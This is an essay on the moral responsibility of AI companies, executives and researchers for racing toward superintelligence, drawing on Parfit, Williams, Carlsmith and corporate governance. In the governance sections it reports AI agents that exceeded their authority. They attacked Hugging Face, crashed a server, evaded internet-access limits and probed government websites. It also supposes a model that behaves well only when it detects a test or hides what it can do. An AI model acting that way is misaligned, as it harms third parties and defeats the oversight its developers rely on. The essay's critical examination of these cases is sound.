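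Parfit later withdrew this. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988), a draft he called very rough, separates what someone ought to do given all the facts from what they ought to do given what they have reason to believe. Given all the facts, X and Y together acted wrongly, but neither acted wrongly individually, since neither shot made things worse for the victim. Blame depends on what each had reason to believe. If neither knew about the other, each tried to cut a man's life short, and Parfit thinks it would be fair to punish both as murderers.

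If X and Y had agreed to shoot together, each would already have acted wrongly by agreeing, because the death wasn't yet overdetermined and his agreement made the other more likely to fire. A similar point applies to AI companies even if they never agreed to anything. A company that has spent years raising money, hiring researchers and announcing ever more powerful models has probably made its rivals more determined. When it decides whether to go ahead with a launch, it can't treat their determination as something it had no part in causing.

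In the hardest version, the gunmen have no agreement and each is certain that the other will fire. Parfit says less about this version, but he argues that X should hold back in cases just short of certainty, because doing so does no harm if Y fires anyway and may save a life if Y holds back too. The two AI companies should wait for the same reason. A company loses nothing by waiting if its rival's launch would kill everyone regardless, and it could save everyone if the rival also waits.

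Other philosophers explain the gunmen's guilt differently. Petersson argues that an act can be wrong because it tends to cause a harm, even if the harm would have happened without it. Each bullet was capable of killing the man. *Overdetermination and Obligation* argues that intentions decide what is permissible in such cases. This view would distinguish a company that builds reluctantly from one that is eager to win, but would be hard to apply to a company whose executives, staff and investors want different things.

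Glover doesn't reject premise 4. According to Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021), a set of notes for an ethics course, he holds that an act isn't wrong if it truly makes no difference, but that close inspection often reveals a difference people had missed. He is therefore suspicious of what he calls the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that lies may come into the world and even rule it, but not through him. Glover thinks people who insist on keeping their own hands clean may be leaving others to suffer the consequences.

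Glover has in mind a case by Bernard Williams. A traveller in South America finds soldiers about to shoot 20 captives, and the officer offers to free 19 if the traveller will shoot the other one himself. If he refuses, all 20 die. Refusing would keep his hands clean, but 19 people he could have saved would die, so Glover's complaint is a strong one.

The no-difference argument has much less force against a company that refuses to build superintelligence. If the first three premises are true, the company's refusal leaves the world no worse off, because a rival will build the same system at the same time. Only the company's owners and staff lose anything. Even someone who cares only slightly about not being the one who endangers billions of people then has enough reason to refuse. At best, the argument shows that building is permitted, so any reason to build must come from something else, such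 as profit, prestige or a belief that the company would do it better.

### Carlsmith and the policy for everyone

In his 2025 essay on joining Anthropic, Carlsmith says that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI don't currently justify anyone building superintelligence, because the risk is too high and nobody has an adequate plan for reducing it. He thinks there is a double-digit percentage chance that this technology destroys humanity's future. He concludes that the only viable justifications for trying to build it appeal to the possibility that someone else will build it instead.

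Carlsmith thinks even people who care only about themselves would probably do better to wait at least a few years while safety research improves. In Bostrom's timing model, a similar wait is best at many double-digit percentage levels of risk.

Carlsmith thinks some appeals to rivals fail. His example is the person who says that others will build it anyway "and I want to be part of the action". He also doesn't think the race makes the danger acceptable. In his view, no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone alive, and a wiser and better coordinated world wouldn't let any of them try.

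One reply to Carlsmith is that each company should follow the policy it wants all of them to follow. If every company stopped, everyone would be safer, so each should stop. Some decision theorists support this by arguing that if two companies reason in the same way, they will probably make the same decision, so each should choose as if it were choosing for both.

Carlsmith answers that some people in the race, and some who might join it, say they would go ahead whatever anyone else did. Their choices aren't correlated with those of a company willing to stop, so its good example won't influence them. One could ask what they would do if they had wiser views, but he finds it less natural to base a decision on the answer.

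Glover found the same weakness in the question "What if everyone did it?" A state in a nuclear standoff might ask this, conclude that it should disarm, and be destroyed because no other state disarmed. The question can be changed to account for what others will really do, but it then becomes much more complicated. The scientist has to ask what would happen if every qualified person took a weapons job that someone equally qualified would otherwise take. The answer is that nothing would change, which returns him to the argument he started with.

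Carlsmith's answer rebuts the claim that a company must always stop, even if no other company does, but it justifies less racing than companies might like. Suppose five companies are building superintelligence, and the only one that would never stop voluntarily is two years behind the others. That company gives the other four a reason to stay ahead of it, but not to race each other, because they could all pause for most of two years and still be ahead.

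A company also has an incentive to sound more determined to build than it is, because a government is less likely to attempt a pause that looks hopeless. Someone who won't follow a good example may still obey a law. This is why Carlsmith supports restraints that governments can enforce on everyone, including people who would otherwise keep building.

Companies that would stop if the others did face a coordination problem. Parfit discusses a case from the philosopher Donald Regan in which two people get the best result if both do one thing, the second-best if both do another, and a bad result if they do different things. Two racing companies may be stuck at the second-best result, which neither can improve alone. "Someone else will build it anyway" is then true for both, but only because each believes it about the other. Parfit thinks two people who want the same result will easily see that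 they should both aim for the best one. But AI companies also want to beat each other, so they need an agreement that lets each check whether the others are complying.

### What a sincere user of the argument owes

Someone who says "I would stop if the others did" is making a claim about the others and should have evidence for it. A company should be able to say which rival would take its place, how far behind that rival is, and why the rival would be no safer. The company should repeat this assessment regularly, since a rival that was six months behind last year may have fallen further behind or given up. Outsiders should also be able to check the evidence, because a company with billions at stake isn't a neutral judge of whether it has to continue.

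In the race model, teams often take fewer precautions when they learn how close their rivals are, so it may be better to show the evidence to a regulator or an independent auditor than to publish it all.

Anyone who sincerely makes this argument believes it would be better if nobody built superintelligence yet, and is building it only because others will. So they also have to support a law or treaty that would stop them and their rivals together. They can still oppose a bad one, such as a law that binds one company and exempts the rest, or an agreement that leaves a single government in control of the technology. But if a company lobbies against every serious proposal for a general halt, its rivals' refusal to stop can't be its only reason for building.

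Finally, the company should say in advance what would make it stop. It might promise to pause if its two closest rivals pause and inspectors confirm it, or if independent reviewers find that its own system is no safer than the one that would replace it. The company loses little by making the first promise if its rivals carry on, and the promise gives each rival a reason to make the same one.

The company should set these conditions early, because stopping gets harder as more money and jobs come to depend on continuing. Carlsmith thinks a time may come when Anthropic should drop out of the race even if nobody else does, and turn to public advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wishes he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out in that case.

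## What are AI companies and their executives responsible for?

Whether Anthropic would ever drop out of the race depends on who could make it do so. The same is true of every frontier company, because "the company" can refer to several parties with different powers. The chief executive and her managers run the training and see the results first. The board can overrule or dismiss her. Whoever elects the directors can replace them, and at some companies that is one founder. If the company itself is a moral agent, it keeps its obligations after all these people have left.

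Suppose a safety team discovers that a half-trained model behaves well only when it detects a test. The chief executive has to decide whether to continue the training run. If she continues and tells nobody, most of the blame for what follows is hers. The directors have an excuse only if they had set up a way for such findings to reach them, since a board that never asks for bad news is to blame for its own ignorance. An owner who filled the board with friends can't complain that they failed to object. The company is responsible for having a procedure that brings such findings to somebody with the power to stop the run, since none of these people can provide one alone.

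Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic can hardly claim, as executives sometimes do, that the law makes them put shareholders first. Both companies are public benefit corporations, whose directors must pursue a stated public purpose as well as profit. Anthropic tells investors in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October to sell shares to the public, that it must balance their financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. OpenAI's rule is stricter on paper, because on questions of safety and security its directors may consider only the company's mission.

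### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In 2024 it proposed ending the non-profit's control of its business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the plan, and OpenAI dropped that proposal. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists what OpenAI promised in return for Delaware's agreement not to object to the revised plan.

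OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the business's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release even when the company's risk thresholds would allow it.

Delaware's list doesn't mention halting a training run. The committee oversees the safety of model development and can require "mitigation measures", which, read broadly, might include halting a run. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't published the contract that defines the committee's powers, so outsiders can't tell whether they include this one.

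The committee has used its power over releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026, in a lawsuit between Musk and Altman, that it had formally requested two delays and that nobody had resisted. He had earlier declined to tell Fortune (2025) whether it had ever held back a release.

A veto over releases comes too late for dangers that arise during testing. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. The company patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its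 own systems had done it.

OpenAI can't claim that it had no warning or no control, since it chose to resume the tests after the crash. Within the company, executives deserve more of the blame if they kept the earlier incidents from the safety committee, but the committee's members share it if they knew and did nothing. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which happened.

The foundation's independence is also doubtful. As of September 2026, everyone on its board except Kolter also sat on the business's board, so if they had removed the business's directors, they would mostly have been removing themselves. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee has its own staff. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the business is the part that "ensures safety" and called the foundation a grantmaking organisation. Still, the coalition's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called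 the final arrangement a substantial improvement on the first proposal, and two delays that met no resistance suggest that the committee isn't powerless.

A board's legal right to dismiss a chief executive may be hard to use if employees are prepared to leave over it. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days.

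### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic's nearest equivalent to the foundation is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. At first the Trust could elect only one of five directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). In April 2026 the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, to the board, and Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees were now a majority.

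The trustees can't dismiss Dario Amodei themselves. They act through the directors they elect and remove, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that they also have no authority over strategy or daily management. If the trustees thought a training run was too dangerous, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the directors would then have to order Amodei to stop. That might work for a launch planned months ahead, but it would be slow if a run had already gone wrong.

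Amodei and his six co-founders will have a separate source of power once the company is public. They will jointly hold a single share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors the Trust doesn't choose. Any four of the seven can direct the share's votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority of the founders agrees, they follow the votes of public shareholders, according to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining.

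Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion shares between the seven founders, and Lichtenberg equates 847 million shares with about 5% of the company. The founders therefore own roughly a tenth of Anthropic but will have a majority of its general votes.

Anthropic defends giving its founders control through a special share by calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" (The Straits Times, *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*). Without the special share, investors could vote out managers who slowed down for safety. The founders have also each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and none of them can act alone. But no outsider can take the special share away if the founders' judgement fails, and all seven have spent years building the company they would have to stop.

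The founders may even be able to overrule the Trust. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that they can with the support of employees, who will have a special class of voting shares. An earlier essay, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, raised a similar worry about stockholders. It is sensible to have some way of overruling trustees, because they can become reckless or corrupt too. But the Trust exists partly to check the founders, so overruling it should require someone outside the company to agree.

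Another complaint is that the trustees know too little about AI safety. The four current trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. thezvi calls the Trust a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Trustees can hire experts, and people who have run large institutions may be better at refusing a chief executive, but they would still have to recognise when to refuse.

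### A company with one controlling founder

Meta has no body like the Trust or the foundation. Mark Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, controls most of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each, so he can replace any director who tries to stop him.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The foundation | The Trust chooses most of them, and the founders effectively choose the rest | Shareholders, among whom Zuckerberg has most of the votes |
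| Who can dismiss the chief executive? | The board | The board | The board, but only if Zuckerberg lets it |
| Who can halt a release against the chief executive's wishes? | The board or the safety committee | The board | Nobody, in practice |
| Who can halt a training run against the chief executive's wishes? | The board, and perhaps the safety committee | The board | Nobody, in practice |

One advantage of founder control is that Zuckerberg could stop a dangerous training run immediately, whatever investors wanted. But shareholders who see a danger that he doesn't can only ask him to act. According to The Straits Times, Meta for years resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to 18 billion dollars to resolve concerns about it.

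### Duties to people who can't enforce them

OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, contains the sentence "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary manages something for another person and must put that person's interests first, as a trustee does with an orphan's inheritance. Normally the beneficiary, or someone acting for her, can demand an account and go to court. Under Delaware law, the state's attorney general represents a non-profit's beneficiaries. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", but only Delaware voters elect the attorney general.

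Anthropic's public duty is even harder to enforce. Delaware's law on public benefit corporations requires directors to balance the interests of people the company affects, but this requirement creates no legal duty to those people. Only stockholders with a large enough holding can sue to enforce it. A person in Malawi whose life Anthropic put at risk would have no claim under this law.

A company can owe duties to people who can't enforce them, as parents do to a baby, and its duty not to endanger people doesn't depend on having a charter. But people who can't check a company have little reason to accept its word that it has behaved well. A company that recognises a duty to humanity should therefore also help create outside bodies that can inspect it and stop it.

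Critics can object that nobody asked OpenAI to be humanity's fiduciary. But under English law, someone who takes charge of a trust without being appointed becomes a *trustee de son tort*, roughly "trustee by his own wrong", and has a trustee's liabilities without any right to the position. Similarly, OpenAI took on obligations by claiming to act for humanity, but the claim gave it no authority to decide what risks humanity should run.

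When Anderson Cooper asked Amodei on *60 Minutes* in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered that no one had. He also said he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI.

Amodei deserves credit for admitting this, but someone who believes he has too much power should give some of it up or help others limit it. In his defence he can cite the Trust and his calls for regulation, while his critics can cite the founders' share. He could reply that nobody elected the shareholders either, and that they would probably be less cautious. That is a fair argument for favouring founders over shareholders, but it doesn't give the public any more say.

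In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If legislators are that slow, they should hurry, but AI companies could also give them more time.

### The promise to stop and assist

The Charter also includes an unusual promise that OpenAI will stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter says this might typically apply when the other project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

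In its Charter, OpenAI promises to stop under a condition it states in advance, as a company in a race should, and it doesn't require the other company to stop too. *Not For Private Gain* notes that this promise remains in the Charter, which OpenAI readopted as part of the 2025 agreements.

OpenAI judges whether the condition applies, which weakens the promise. It can say that a rival isn't safety-conscious enough, or that OpenAI will reach AGI first. The second claim will seem most plausible when the companies are close together, which is also when the race is most dangerous. Altman has said he expects OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026, so on his view it's possible that no rival will ever qualify. OpenAI could make the promise more credible by letting an outside panel decide when it applies. The coalition has asked OpenAI to explain how it has prepared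 to keep the promise.

Anthropic has made no matching promise. It defends being at the frontier by arguing that safety researchers most need to study the most capable models, and that a careful company at the frontier can influence the others. This defence works only while Anthropic is more careful than its rivals, and the company has changed some of its promises about how careful it will be.

### Anthropic's dropped pledge

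In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic sets its own rules for matching safeguards to the dangers of its models. In earlier versions, the company pledged to pause development if adequate safeguards weren't ready. It dropped that pledge in Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

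Defenders of a company that drops a pledge to pause can argue that stopping alone might give the lead to someone more reckless, and that a company that no longer intends to keep a pledge should say so openly before it has to act on it. Both points are reasonable. Critics reply that the pledge mattered most in a close race, because a company with a comfortable lead gives up little by pausing.

The new rule has a further problem if rivals copy it. Suppose two companies are a month apart and neither has adequate safeguards. Each sees that it has no significant lead and carries on. Both would be following the rule, but neither would pause, even if both wanted to. A verified promise from each company to pause if the other did would avoid this.

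Whether a company may break a promise is a moral question as well as a strategic one. Normally, only the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. Anthropic could answer that its pledge was a policy, open to revision, rather than a promise to anyone in particular. But some people may have taken jobs there because of the pledge, and legislators may have thought strict laws less urgent because of it. The company owed those people its reasons and a chance to object, even if it was right to change the pledge.

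OpenAI has had similar trouble with its Preparedness Framework, which sets out when a model is safe to release. The company had said it would update the framework before any model reached a "critical" level of danger, but Not For Private Gain reports that it gave its model Astra that rating for hacking ability without updating the framework first. In May 2026 OpenAI had also published a second, narrower framework to comply with SB 53 and European rules, which omits the first one's commitment to stop further development at the critical level. California can penalise the company for breaking the second framework, so OpenAI's legally enforceable commitments are weaker than its voluntary ones.

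This is a predictable result of a law that penalises companies for breaking rules they write themselves. An executive can reduce her company's legal risk by promising less. She is still responsible for any commitments she removes, although legislators share the blame for giving her the incentive.

### The pauses of August and September

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Not For Private Gain credits OpenAI for slowing down and admitting that it needed new safeguards, but criticizes it for improvising measures it should have written down beforehand.

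A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in a training run got round limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

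On 28 September, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI interrupted valuable work twice in two months while Anthropic was close behind, which is strong evidence against the claim that a company in a race can't stop. OpenAI may have lost ground as a result. After Anthropic's October filing, thezvi judged that Anthropic clearly had the best product again, although nobody knows how much the pauses contributed.

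The shelved release is the most encouraging case, because OpenAI acted on a test result before the model reached the public. Both pauses came after its agents had gone beyond their limits. In all three cases, OpenAI itself decided when to stop and kept control over when to resume. A company deserves praise for choosing to be careful, but the public can't rely on it to make the same choice next time.

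### Calls to pace the frontier

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own. Altman agreed that the frontier needs pacing and pledged that OpenAI would accept embedded evaluators too.

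Zuckerberg was less convinced and implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His example was Meta's decision to delay one of its own models over safety and security concerns. This view has some merit, since a company knows its own models best and a general slowdown would also delay harmless work. But a company that decides alone also has to consider what it will lose to competitors, and Amodei wants coordination to remove that pressure.

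Amodei and Altman have committed to evaluators but not to any particular pace of development. thezvi reads Anthropic's October filing as confirming that the company won't slow down unless the whole industry does. In the filing, Anthropic also describes "closing the loop", in which AI systems help to build their successors, as central to its business, and warns that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

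Critics say Anthropic calls for slower AI development while telling investors it plans to move faster and beat its competitors. Defenders can answer that the two positions are consistent, because a company can want a limit on how fast everyone develops AI and still keep pace with its competitors until there is one. They can also say that a company has to warn investors about competition in its prospectus. The defence depends on how hard Anthropic works for such a limit. Embedded evaluators are a real start, because they could help verify a joint pause.

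Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much choice it has in the meantime. At the end of June 2026, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. thezvi quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that it must pay around $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it can't cancel. Spread evenly, that is $45 to $64 billion a year, so its savings would cover two to three years of payments even if it earned nothing. thezvi puts the total at roughly $800 billion, in which case the savings would last between one and two years.

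A company that paused training would still have revenue, because customers would keep paying for its existing models. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, even when its models had fallen behind OpenAI's in practical use. It could probably afford to stop training for several months, perhaps a year.

A longer pause would be much harder, partly because of contracts that Anthropic's executives chose to sign. If they say in 2029 that the company can't afford to stop, they will have helped to create that constraint. Some payments under these contracts are due "regardless of actual usage", so before directors approve such contracts, they should ask how long the company could still afford to pause.

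## What are researchers and engineers responsible for?

Anthropic buys computing power through contracts, but it also needs people who can use that power to build a working model. Few of these people could stop a training run alone, but enough of them could stop one by acting together.

Whether researchers and engineers do wrong by helping a company build superintelligent AI depends partly on whether the company does wrong, because nobody can be complicit in something innocent. An engineer who has good reason to think her company's work will save far more people than it endangers bears little blame. But many researchers keep working in the industry even though they believe it is taking risks it has no right to take.

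### Two theories of complicity

Complicity is responsibility for knowingly contributing to a wrong that others carry out. In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz considers cases in which no single contributor seems to make a difference. In February 1945, hundreds of Allied bombers set fire to Dresden and killed about 25,000 people. The city would still have burned without any one of the airmen, but Kutz holds each of them accountable because he meant to do his part in something the crews were doing together.

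Under Kutz's principle, being replaceable is no excuse for someone who shares in a joint project. But the principle alone doesn't settle how much blame each participant deserves, such as the officer who planned the raid or the mechanic who fuelled the planes.

In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), Chiara Lepora, a doctor who has worked for aid agencies, and the philosopher Robert Goodin offer a way to compare people who contribute to a wrong. Roughly, they multiply the badness of the wrong by the contributor's responsibility for her own act and by the size of her contribution, then add something if she shares the wrongdoer's purpose. Her responsibility depends on whether she acted voluntarily, knew she was contributing and knew that the project was wrong. Her contribution is larger if the wrong couldn't go ahead without it, and smaller if somebody else would readily have made it. Because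 these factors are multiplied, someone who couldn't have known what she was helping with isn't complicit, however terrible the wrong was.

Lepora and Goodin also think being complicit can be right. After the Rwandan genocide of 1994, many of the killers fled to refugee camps in Zaire, took control of them and stole food that aid agencies had brought. The French section of Médecins Sans Frontières left, while other agencies stayed because refugees would have died without them. An agency that stayed was helping the killers, but it may also have been doing the best thing it could.

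### Four jobs at one company

Suppose it is wrong for a frontier company to train its next system, because the system might kill everyone and the company has neither evidence that it is safe nor the authority to take that risk. The two theories differ on which members of its staff are responsible.

| Job | Does she mean to help build the system? | How central is her work? | How much does she know about the danger? | How easily could the company replace her? |
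|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training larger models | Yes | Essential | A lot | With difficulty, if she is senior |
| Safety research | Usually, if it can be made safe | Essential if releases depend on it | The most | With difficulty |
| Security | Partly | Important | Something | Within months |
| Payroll | Hardly | Remote | What she reads in the news | Within weeks |

A researcher who trains larger models is complicit under both theories. She shares in the project as much as anyone, she knows the arguments about its dangers, and the system could not exist without work like hers.

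The safety researcher's case is harder, because her work can make the system less dangerous and also help the company launch it. Suppose her new method removes 10% of the risk, and this persuades the executives to launch a year earlier. If other researchers would have removed as much risk during that year anyway, everyone faces the same danger a year sooner. Her work does more good if it can also produce a reason to stop, for example by showing that a model is hiding what it can do.

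Security staff stop thieves from copying the model and running it without safeguards. After the attack on Hugging Face, their job clearly also includes containing the company's own agents. Even someone who wanted the company to close would want it to have good security until then. Good security also protects the company's lead, which may help it keep racing, but this job still seems the easiest of the three technical jobs to justify.

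A payroll clerk who has read a newspaper in 2026 knows something about the danger. But she intends only that people get paid, and the company could hire a contractor to do her job. Her complicity is slight, unless she owns stock and hopes the company will win the race, in which case she also shares its purpose.

### George the chemist

Bernard Williams's essay *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973) describes George, a chemist in poor health who can't find work and has small children to support. An older colleague can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes these weapons, but the colleague replies that if he refuses, the job will go to someone without such scruples who will pursue the research with more zeal.

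If only consequences matter, George should accept the job, since his family gains and weapons research advances more slowly. Williams doubts that this is right, because George has built his life around certain convictions, and a theory that requires him to set them aside whenever someone else's plans make that useful leaves him little life of his own. Williams calls this a threat to George's integrity. He also denies that George is as responsible for what his rival would do as for his own actions.

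George's taking the job helps the world only because he would be less productive than his rival. To be less productive, he has to work slowly or badly while his employer believes he is doing his best. A researcher who joined a frontier company to slow down its training runs would have to deceive her employer in the same way. A safety researcher needn't deceive anyone, because the company hired her to reduce the danger. The consequences give her a stronger reason than George has to take the job, and her convictions may also count in favour of it.

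Whether a researcher can keep her job with integrity depends on her convictions. Someone who has spent ten years trying to make AI safe might betray hers by leaving, even if a colleague with different convictions might have to leave. Researchers also have to weigh integrity against other people's lives. If a researcher's work really would prevent 3.2 million expected deaths, as in the example of the two racing companies, refusing to do it just to feel at peace with herself would be self-indulgent. But people who want a job tend to overestimate the good they would do in it.

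### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in early 1944. He feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first and thought that only the threat of retaliation could deter Hitler from using it. Late that year he learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

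In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat tried to explain why his colleagues stayed. Some were curious to see whether the bomb would work and put off the moral questions until after the test. Some thought it would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. But he believed most had no scruples about the work and were content to let other people decide how to use it.

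Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project for a reason AI researchers often give for their own work, that somebody worse would otherwise build the technology first. He treated this as a claim that could turn out to be false, and he left when it did. An AI researcher can follow his example by deciding in advance what would show that her own reason no longer applies. For instance, if she joined her company because it was more careful than its rivals, she should check whether that is still true when it drops a safety pledge.

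The comparison fails in other ways. Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb by the time Rotblat left, whereas frontier companies can see their competitors releasing new models every few months. Security officers also suspected Rotblat of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. His departure didn't delay the bomb, which was tested successfully less than seven months later. His influence came afterwards, through the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons, and he shared the Nobel Peace Prize with Pugwash in 1995, 50 years after the test. A researcher who expects superintelligence within a few years can't count on having that long to change people's minds.

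### Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in late 2025 even though he put the risk at a double-digit percentage and thought no private company should be able to impose it. He also wrote that Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in human extinction, and that everyone who chooses to work there should face this directly.

He went mainly for the job itself, which was to help write the document that sets out how Claude should behave. He thought his background in philosophy suited him to it. He concedes that most of the danger may come from systems that disobey such a document, in which case improving its wording won't help much. But he thinks a badly written document could also lead an obedient system to do terrible things, much as King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He also wanted to see from the inside how companies make the decisions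 he had been writing about for years.

Carlsmith distinguishes whether an institution is harmful from whether a particular role in it is. He says a new employee by default strengthens whatever her employer is already doing, so if the employer does harm, she should expect to do harm too. Her own work can outweigh this effect if it counters the harm. He thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, though he is less sure than he would like to be, and says he might be right to work there even if that were false.

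A safety researcher could do more good than harm at a company that, as a whole, makes the world more dangerous. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. Divided equally, that is 16,000 per employee. A researcher whose work prevented 3.2 million expected deaths would do far more good than her share of the harm. Equal shares are a crude measure, since a payroll clerk adds much less to the risk than the people who train the models. Any estimate of the deaths her work prevents is also a guess, and an error in it could reverse the answer.

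Carlsmith accepts that taking a job might be wrong even if its effects are good. On this question, he relies mostly on his intuition that some people he knows, including the safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, are right to work at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because most of us find it hard to believe that thoughtful friends are doing something seriously wrong.

One reader of Carlsmith's essay commented that it "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". The reader also said Carlsmith had ignored an obvious alternative, opposing the company and working for an international treaty as a lobbyist, diplomat or public speaker. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently.

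Carlsmith addresses part of the objection. He thinks somebody has to use any time gained by restraining AI to learn how to make it safe, and that a company can help bring about restraints by sharing evidence of danger. But the critic asked whether a gifted writer who thinks the industry needs restraining would do more good outside it. Carlsmith chose not to explain in the essay how he compared the job with his other options, so readers can't check his answer to that question.

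Readers also asked why someone who might have to judge whether a model was safe would accept shares that could lose value if he said no. Carlsmith replied that he would take the shares for now and might give them up later. He wanted the freedom to donate, support his family and pay for his own projects. These are ordinary reasons, but they also make shares hard to give up. He was stricter about his freedom to speak. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said he would consider losing the freedom to write as he wished a strong reason to leave.

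### Coxon and Hubinger

According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months, giving up shares, the first of which would have become his two months later. He specialised in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, so his work was the kind that contributes most directly to larger models.

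Coxon accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of acting irresponsibly. Yet he told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, Mint reports. He worried that pressure to win would lead companies to skip steps later. This weakens the accusation as a report of misconduct, but he seems to have meant that taking part in the race is itself irresponsible. In posts translated by Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he argued that anyone who joins the race to solve its safety problems needs extraordinary confidence that there is no better option.

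Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded by agreeing with Coxon about the danger, but he stayed in his job. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic is trying its best but does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

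Stanciuc describes Coxon and Hubinger as reaching opposite conclusions about whether the race justifies continuing their work. But Coxon's work made models more capable, while Hubinger's is meant to reveal and reduce their dangers, so it may have been right for Coxon to stop and for Hubinger to continue. Hubinger's public admission also gave voters and politicians information they would not have had if he had stayed silent out of loyalty. His staying would be harder to defend if Anthropic used it as proof that the problem was under control.

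### What experts owe everyone else

Hubinger's admission matters because outsiders can't easily judge the danger. The philosopher Heather Douglas argues in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009) that scientists have to consider what will happen if their claims are wrong. Before telling a minister that a system is safe, a researcher should therefore demand stronger evidence when an error could kill millions than when it would only waste money.

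Maria Hedlund and Erik Persson, researchers at Lund University, think AI experts have a larger duty than other people to steer the technology, because they know more about it and are better placed to influence it. They think this duty includes making a reasonable effort to foresee harmful side effects, even when neither the law nor a manager requires it. No programmer can foresee everything alone, but experts could foresee much more by pooling their knowledge. Hedlund and Persson also think it is dangerous to give experts too much power. They want experts to explain the technology and warn about it, while the public decides which values it should serve.

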